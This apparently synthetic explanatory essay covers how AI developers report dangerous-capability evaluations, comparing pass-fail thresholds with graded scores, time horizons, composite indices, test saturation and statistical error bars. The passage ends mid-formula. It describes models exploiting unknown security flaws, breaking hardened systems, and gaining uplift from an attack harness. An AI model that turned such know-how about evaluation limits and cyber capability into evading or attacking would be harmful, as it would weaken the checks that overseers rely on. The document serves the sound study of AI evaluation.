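# Pass-fail thresholds and graded scores in reporting dangerous AI capabilities

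## What a threshold verdict says and what a graded score says

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during development and before release. Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research, which could create new dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them.

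A test of this kind starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and by what steps. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety policy, testers check whether a model can supply the sensitive information needed at each of five stages of a biological weapon's development and use, from the first idea to the release of the agent. This includes help with troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Some of the tests are automated, which makes them easy enough to repeat for every new model. The others rely on people. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and laboratory studies can measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it.

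A test result depends on the tester as well as the model. A model that refuses to answer or has no tools will do badly on a test it could otherwise pass. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests with its strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to elicit more from the same model.

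A developer can report only whether a model has crossed a stated line, which is a threshold verdict, or where the model falls on a scale with many values, which is a graded score. The score might be the share of tasks the model solved or how much faster people worked with its help. Anyone who has the score and knows the line can work out the verdict. Statisticians call this step dichotomizing, which means replacing a value on a scale with one of two categories, above or below a cut. Developers had a reason for adopting it even though readers can't recover the score from the verdict alone.

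### Promises made in advance

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that the policy had to deal with risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. The models of 2023 were essentially chat windows, and heavy precautions against bioweapons would have made little sense for them. Anthropic therefore promised that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, it would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

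Anthropic hoped the promise would influence its own staff, by making safeguards a condition of launching a product, and its competitors, by giving them something to match. OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists versions of its own from May 2024 onward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

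Part of the case for setting the line in advance is practical. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, points out that protection against biological or advanced cyber threats can take a long time to build, so a developer that waits until the danger is plain starts too late. The Forum also argues from accountability, since decisions about safety become ad hoc without a line set in advance. The accountability argument seems stronger. A company with a finished model and a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to find a borderline result reassuring, and a line it drew a year earlier leaves it less freedom to do so.

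A threshold verdict also lets outsiders who know no microbiology check whether a company that announced a crossing then introduced the safeguards it had promised. Whether the model has crossed the threshold is harder to check because the answer often depends on tests that the company keeps private, an objection Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) raise in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. At least one company, Anthropic, has also loosened its commitment to safeguards. Since February 2026 its policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer binds itself unconditionally to the recommendations.

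### Capability thresholds, test cutoffs and risk thresholds

People use the word "threshold" for three different things.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. One example is "can help a novice make a known biological weapon," which no test measures directly.

A test cutoff is a score on a particular test that a developer takes as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI calls its cutoffs "indicative thresholds" and fixes them before testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has similar "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. Google DeepMind sets them to trigger early, so that a model does not cross the capability threshold unnoticed between full assessments. A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between the highest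 score it treats as safe and the capability threshold.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, based on accident data and well-understood failure modes. AI developers have no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as the main reason capability thresholds have become the usual choice, since developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and capabilities track risk better than training compute does. OpenAI defines the size of harm it worries about as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't attach the probability that a risk threshold also requires.

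Labels for thresholds are easily used inconsistently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed the "risk thresholds". Two pages later, a table lists the same thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold".

Test scores, abilities and risks need to be kept separate because getting from a score to a risk takes two inferences, and both can go wrong. The inference from score to ability fails when the test covers the wrong thing. A model can answer written questions on virology and still be of little use in a laboratory. Anthropic has found that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, but that this doesn't show the risk is high. The inference from ability to risk depends on facts outside the model: how many people would try to misuse it, how well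 the safeguards hold, and how much damage one success would do.

Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because such a model should lack the abilities that the serious scenarios require. This inference is fair if the list of scenarios is complete and the levels are low enough. In a report written under this framework, "not reached" is therefore also a judgement about risk, even if no one has estimated the risk separately.

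OpenAI leaves room for judgement one step earlier, between the cutoff and the capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, receives the automatic test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research first. If the scores are below the cutoffs, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability, but it does not have to. A published verdict from OpenAI is therefore the committee's judgement of the evidence as a whole and may not follow directly from a test score.

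### The wording of the current thresholds

The table gives the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in the latest published versions of the three policies. OpenAI's version is the oldest. The company announced in its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would develop the framework further, but in September it was still applying the 2025 text.

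| Developer and version | Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Ability |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Ability, against a baseline |
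| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |

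OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model at High, and during development for a model at Critical, because it expects a model at Critical to pose a new kind of threat rather than add to an existing one.

The last column marks a real difference. Anthropic and OpenAI ask what a model can do or help someone do. Google DeepMind asks what would follow in the world. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that one succeeds, times the harm per success, and a model's ability fixes none of these by itself. Taken literally, a model could reach Google DeepMind's level without changing at all, because more attackers had taken an interest in it. Anterola and colleagues, who build models of expected harm for such cases, found the same split in the thresholds for cyberattacks. They conclude that one and the same model could meet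 OpenAI's High level and not yet trigger Google DeepMind's. (Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks.)

Neither style is used consistently across a whole policy. Google DeepMind words one of its levels for AI research as a plain ability to fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two parts, an ability and an observed doubling of the pace of progress.

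The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For its separate threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A model that adds a lot to the tools of 2021 may add less to the models of 2023, so one company could report "crossed" and another "not crossed" even if they agree on the facts.

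### Yes-or-no actions and graded evidence

Many safeguards are either on or off, such as activating a filter or delaying a model's release. The evidence for using them can still be a graded score rather than a yes or a no, as OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Ruling out a threshold means showing, with stated confidence, that a model is below it, and failing to show that the model is above it is not enough. In early August, OpenAI could not show that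 Astra was either above or below the threshold. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it added monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from several kinds of evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Such a result is an example of saturation, where models score so near the top of a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI also worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a fresh version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while working on it. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened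 browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

None of this was a yes-or-no result. OpenAI turned it into a yes-or-no verdict because its framework attaches duties to a "Critical" rating. But the most urgent safeguards followed from a weaker finding, that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability.

A developer can therefore publish graded evidence and still act by a fixed rule, since a rule can take a number or a degree of confidence as its input. Defenders of the plain verdict reasonably object that graded evidence gives a company more room to argue about what the results mean, so a promise that seemed firm becomes a matter of interpretation. But this concern is about who controls the rule. If a company fixes the rule before the test and follows it, publishing the score along with the verdict only makes its compliance easier to check. Some actions also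 come in degrees. For example, OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to others later.

### A model that solves 92 of 200 tasks

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a test of 200 tasks that stand in for some dangerous ability, and each task is either solved or failed. Before testing, the developer sets the cutoff at 50%, or 100 tasks. The new model solves 92, or 46%, so the developer reports that it has not crossed the threshold.

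The report is correct by the developer's own rule. Someone who reads only the words "not crossed" is still missing a good deal:

- How close it was. A model that solved 2 tasks would have earned the same two words, and so would one that solved 99.
- Whether the result would hold on a second try. Models do not perform identically from run to run, and a different set of 200 tasks might have suited this one better. Eight more solutions would have reversed the verdict.
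- How hard the testers tried. They may have given the model one attempt at each task or twenty, with good tools or none.
- Which 108 tasks it failed. If they all belong to one step that an attacker cannot skip, the model may be of little use to him. If they lie scattered across every step, a moderately skilled attacker might fill the gaps himself.
- What the previous model scored. After 44%, a score of 46% looks like a plateau. After 15%, the next model will probably cross.
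- Why the cutoff is 50%. The figure may come from a comparison with human experts, or somebody may have liked a round number. Behind this lies the question of how many times more probable a score of 46% would be if the model had the dangerous ability than if it lacked it. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and a cutoff does not supply it.
- Whether the developer has ruled the ability out or has only failed to find it.

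Publishing "46%" would answer the first of these questions, and the count of 200 tasks would help with the second, but the others would stay open. Without the earlier score, the test conditions and the pattern of failures, a reader can do little more with a percentage than compare it with 50%.

The bare percentage also lacks the verdict's link to a commitment. "Not crossed" means that the developer set a threshold in advance, that the result fell below it, and that the promised safeguards are not yet due. A score of 46% reported without a threshold doesn't commit the developer to anything, and the developer can decide afterwards what would have counted as too high.

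## Choosing a measure that can show degrees

The developer that reported 46% chose to count solved tasks. It could instead have counted completed steps, compared people who had the model with people who didn't, or placed the model on a common scale with other models. These measures differ in how much warning they give.

A score shows degrees of danger well if it starts to rise long before a model reaches the capability threshold and can keep rising after the model gets there. Equal increases in the score should also represent similar gains in capability. Otherwise, a reader who learns that a model gained ten points can't tell whether it has covered half the remaining distance to the threshold or a tenth.

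In 2024 METR argued for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" metric, rather than a single indicator of danger, in an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could carry out harmful tasks by themselves. With such a metric, a developer could work out how the score grows with computing power, forecast the next model's score and express its safety margin in the same units. Under the protocol, the developer still compares the score with thresholds for actions such as release, after adjusting it to allow for later training and better elicitation. The even scale was meant to help people anticipate when a model would reach a threshold.

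### Success rates and partial credit

The simplest graded score is a success rate, the share of repeated attempts at a task in which the model succeeds. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported success rates for two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the model starts with a foothold and has to complete an attack. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The new version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

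The gap between 3 and 6 matters a great deal to an attacker who gets one try, but less to one who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation works for repeated attempts at one task, but not for an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would probably not have helped with the tasks it always failed, so a report should give the success rate for each task as well as the overall rate.

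A success rate also hides partial progress, because a model that never completes "Cooling Tower" scores zero whether it fails at the first step or the last. Giving partial credit for completed steps mostly solves this problem. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes against the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) it has used. AISI concluded from its range experiments, which went up to 100 million tokens, that performance would probably keep improving with a bigger budget, especially for recent models. Ten pass-fail results would give little support for that conclusion.

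The steps are not equally hard or equally harmful, though. Each step depends on the one before it, so when a model gets stuck, testers can't see whether it could have done the later steps. They could learn more by starting some runs after that step. A model that stops at step 16 also may not have done half the damage, because the data the attacker wanted may be reachable only after step 30. A step count is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a measure of harm.

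### How all-or-nothing scoring can make progress look sudden

If a model must complete every step of a task and has the same independent chance of success at each, its chance of completing a ten-step task is the per-step chance raised to the tenth power. The table also shows a 32-step task.

| Success at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
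| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% per step has made steady progress. Someone who sees only the ten-step results sees a model that went from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. With a 50% cutoff, the first two rows would be marked "not crossed" and the third "crossed". On the longer task, the same improvement hardly shows until late.

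This arithmetic underlies a long dispute about whether AI abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If that holds for dangerous abilities, the trend across smaller models may give a developer no warning.

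Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A metric such as exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their finding that such scores jump while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under another metric. It also questions how Schaeffer and his co-authors analysed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Schaeffer's team found no emergence under most of its metrics, but their case against all-or-nothing scoring rested partly on a cutoff of their own, since they counted a case as emergent only if its "emergence score" exceeded 100, which the survey considers a very strict requirement. They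 did allow that some real discontinuities could exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out. That paper used continuous measures to look inside small models and still found abrupt changes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about dangerous capabilities. An attacker usually needs every step to work, so the rise from 11% to 60% makes a real difference to him even if per-step success improved gradually. A report on a long task should give both per-step success, which is the better basis for a forecast, and whole-task success, which better reflects the consequences.

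### Uplift in a controlled trial

Several of the biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which the model's own test results don't measure. Researchers can measure this in a controlled trial by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing how they do. If 2 of 20 novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 6 of 20 complete it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of three.

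The same difference in percentage points can be a different ratio elsewhere on the scale. A rise from 50% to 70% is also 20 points, but only a factor of 1.4. A report should therefore give each group's success rate so that readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio.

Uplift can also be negative. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarizes a METR trial in which early-2025 models made experienced software developers 19% slower. This evidence is old and concerns weak models and experts rather than novices, but it shows why a model's good score on coding tasks doesn't reliably mean that people will work faster with it.

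Uplift comes closest of the measures here to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold for biology. But measuring it is slow and expensive, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time a trial ends. A small trial can easily miss a modest effect, so the Frontier Model Forum asks that realistic simulations of a threat have enough statistical power, which mostly means enough participants, to detect an effect that matters. The task also needs the right difficulty. If 18 of 20 people succeed without the model, the trial leaves almost no room for uplift.

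### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure reports a length of time rather than the share of tasks solved. The 2024 protocol sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level's tasks taking about four times as long as those in the level below. A developer would average the model's success rate within each level and add up the averages. The sum, L, converts to a horizon of 4^L minutes.

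One of METR's hypothetical models succeeds at 70% of day-long tasks and at nothing longer, which gives it a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another succeeds at only 40% of day-long tasks but also at 20% of month-long ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. METR's example of a month-long task is finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm that exploits it and turning the network into a botnet, so the second model may well be more worrying despite its lower score.

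Since March 2025 METR has used a fitted curve. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on each task several times, and finds the curve that best predicts success from task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, expressed in human working time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

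The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes their logarithm, which makes the trend approximately straight and a doubling the natural unit. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. AISI applies the method to cybersecurity at 80% reliability. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, so progress may not be gradual even on a graded measure.

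The published figures are now well behind the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its numbers from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. In March, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of October, the May update was still the last one logged.

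The 12-hour figure is uncertain even apart from the error bars, which for recent models often span a factor of two in each direction. In January, METR's suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about optimizing AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

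The fitting method can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model improves. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. In a case like this, a reader who compares two models by the 50% horizon alone could rank the better one lower.

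Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizon. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear rules for success, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between fields, so a 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how much a model could help someone work with a pathogen.

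### Composite indices

Another way to get a long scale is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the statistical model estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

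A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can place a model on the scale even if the model hasn't taken every test.

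The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch says that a gain of ten points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But this depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Epoch warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the score. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, but nobody has shown that they correspond to any fixed increase in danger.

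A composite is good for detecting a change in the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden acceleration, such as might follow if AI automated AI research. A composite is less useful for detecting a narrow danger, because a highly specialized model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field. The dangerous model might be a specialized one, for example in biology. Epoch now publishes separate indices for some fields, including cybersecurity.

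Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Such an index can diverge widely from a narrower test, as it did for an unreleased Anthropic model known as Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, puts Model 2 ahead by only 1.5 points on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

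Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the broad skills the composite index measures. If so, CoBench is the more relevant measure for a threshold about automating AI research, and the index would have hidden most of the change.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

Every score that stops at 100% loses information near the top, where it becomes close to a pass-fail result. Under Epoch's formula, the expected ARC-AGI score rises by 47 percentage points between 140 and 150 on the index. Between 165 and 175 it rises by only about 1.4 points, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide.

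The time horizon has no stated maximum, but it can't be measured reliably far beyond the length of the longest task available. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the result without it.

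METR has the same trouble with its own suite. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged version "nearly saturated".

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model saturates the test by getting a full score, the developer loses that evidence, though the score doesn't show that the model has the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a test of running influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people.

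The problem now affects Anthropic's main risk assessments. In its August 2026 report, the company said it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) quotes the reason, which is that the company's most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Its conclusions then have to rest on other evidence. In February, when most of its autonomy tests were already saturated, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR noted in a review. Those staff may know a great deal, but an outsider can't repeat their judgments on the next model.

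The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks, and sometimes a test already contains them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a group of difficult ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real risk. An average over the whole test would dilute these gains, so a developer should report results on the hard tasks separately.

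Writing new tests can weaken accountability. METR warned in its 2024 protocol that developers under pressure could design the replacements to produce the result they wanted. Running the old and new tests side by side on several models makes this easier to notice and preserves the trend.

### A precise score on the wrong task

A graded score doesn't help if the task has little to do with the threat. Epoch AI examined how eight AI developers test for biological risk and found that most relied on publicly described benchmarks. Models had rapidly saturated these, including benchmarks meant to capture practical laboratory skill, but it remained unclear what this implied about real weapons. Even a precise score on such a test, such as 71.4% with a careful error bar, is therefore of little use for judging the threat. AISI's ranges also fall short, because they have no active defenders and don't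 penalize a model for setting off alerts.

A pass-fail verdict based on the same test has the same flaw, but a graded score makes the flaw easier to find. If researchers have scores and uplift results for several models, they can check whether the models with higher scores help people more. With only "crossed" and "not crossed", they would have just two groups to compare, and one would often be empty. The discrepancy between the AECI and CoBench results for Model 2 also came to light because both were numbers.

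But the objection still has force when a developer chooses what to measure. The developer should choose the task based on the threat model, and only then look for the finest scale that the task allows. A rough judgement from experts who watched novices in the laboratory may be worth more than a precise score on an automated question set, even though question sets easily produce smooth curves and laboratory studies are messy. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that tests of the bottlenecks in an attack depend on experts to identify the abilities that matter and set the difficulty.

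A test can use the right task under the wrong conditions. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get, unaided, through an intrusion into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness (software that guides a model through the work), and that model matched Claude Mythos.

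## Stating how uncertain the score is

Error bars usually cover chance variation in which tasks were in the test and how the model did on them in a particular run. They leave out mistakes in how the testers ran or graded the test, which can have a larger effect. An error bar on Booz Allen's ranking, for example, would probably not have shown the effect of a harness. A developer that reports 46% should estimate both the chance variation and the error from testing mistakes if it can.

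Many evaluators publish scores without formal confidence intervals or significance tests. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists five influential tests of AI agents whose creators did this, including SWE-bench and GAIA. The paper attributes the omission to cost, since an agent may need a long series of paid steps to attempt each task.

### An interval for 92 out of 200

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods from other sciences to tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The model has some true success rate on the whole pool, and its score on the sample is an estimate of that rate. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is

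SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the model that solved 92 of 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 46% score, from 39% to 53%. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The 50% cutoff lies inside the interval, but the interval doesn't give the probability that the true rate is above the cutoff. To calculate that, the developer needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate seemed before the test. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With that prior, the distribution for the true rate after the test is a beta distribution with parameters 93 and 109 (the successes and failures, plus one each), which gives a probability of about 13% that the true rate is 50%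 or higher. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges that people tend to misread confidence intervals as statements of this kind, which is a fair argument for calculating the probability directly.

### Tasks that come in groups

The calculation assumes that each task is drawn independently from the pool. But test writers often produce several variants of one problem, and a model that can do one variant can probably do the others.

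Suppose the 200 tasks form 40 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. (At 0, one result is no guide to another in the same group. At 1, the model solves all five or none.) Miller's formula for the clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the result on task i in group c, scored 1 or 0, and s̄ is the average score. If every group has m tasks, each task has m − 1 partners, and each product averages ρ × p(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation. The formula then shrinks to

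SE²(clustered) = SE² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.5.

| | 200 independent tasks | 40 groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 95% interval | 39% to 53% | 36% to 56% |
| Chance that the true rate is 50% or more (flat prior) | 13% | 22% |
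| Equivalent number of independent tasks | 200 | 91 |

The score is still 92 out of 200. A developer that publishes the number of tasks but not the number of groups leads its readers to use the left-hand column.

The adjustment can be much bigger than this. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so developers have to calculate the adjustment from their own data. METR faces the same problem with its time horizons, because its roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families. It recalculates the horizon on many random resamples of the data, drawing families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task.

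### What repeated runs can narrow

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score changes when the same test is repeated. They ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst runs of each set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero didn't remove the variation.

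One set-up, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Miller's simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of 500 tasks. Squaring both figures shows that about half the variance came from the model's inconsistency and half from the choice of tasks. More runs of the same tasks would therefore never bring the standard error below about 1.5 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting this split as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. For DeepSWE-preview it would be about 0.5.

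The choice of tasks adds uncertainty to a score only when the developer wants to know how the model would perform on questions outside the test. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's results vary between runs. A dangerous capability evaluation nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since the problems an attacker wants to solve won't come from the developer's test.

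Miller also gives a formula for comparing two models on the same tasks:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. If the previous model solved 44% of the 200 tasks, the new one gained two points. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of that gain is 5.0 points when r is 0 and 3.5 points when r is 0.5, so the result can't distinguish a plateau from continued improvement at a fair pace. A rise from 15% to 46% would rule out a plateau.

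### Small tests and hierarchical models

The simple formula fails badly on small tests. If a model fails all 20 tasks, p is zero and so is the standard error, as if the developer were certain that the model could never succeed. But under a flat prior, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above 13%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, object to Miller's approach on these grounds. They work at AISI, where tests of agents can have fewer than 20 results per group. AISI's *HiBayES*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that a single task often costs hundreds of dollars to solve. Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the groups have different success rates but that these rates come from a common distribution. In its simplest form:

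solved_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)
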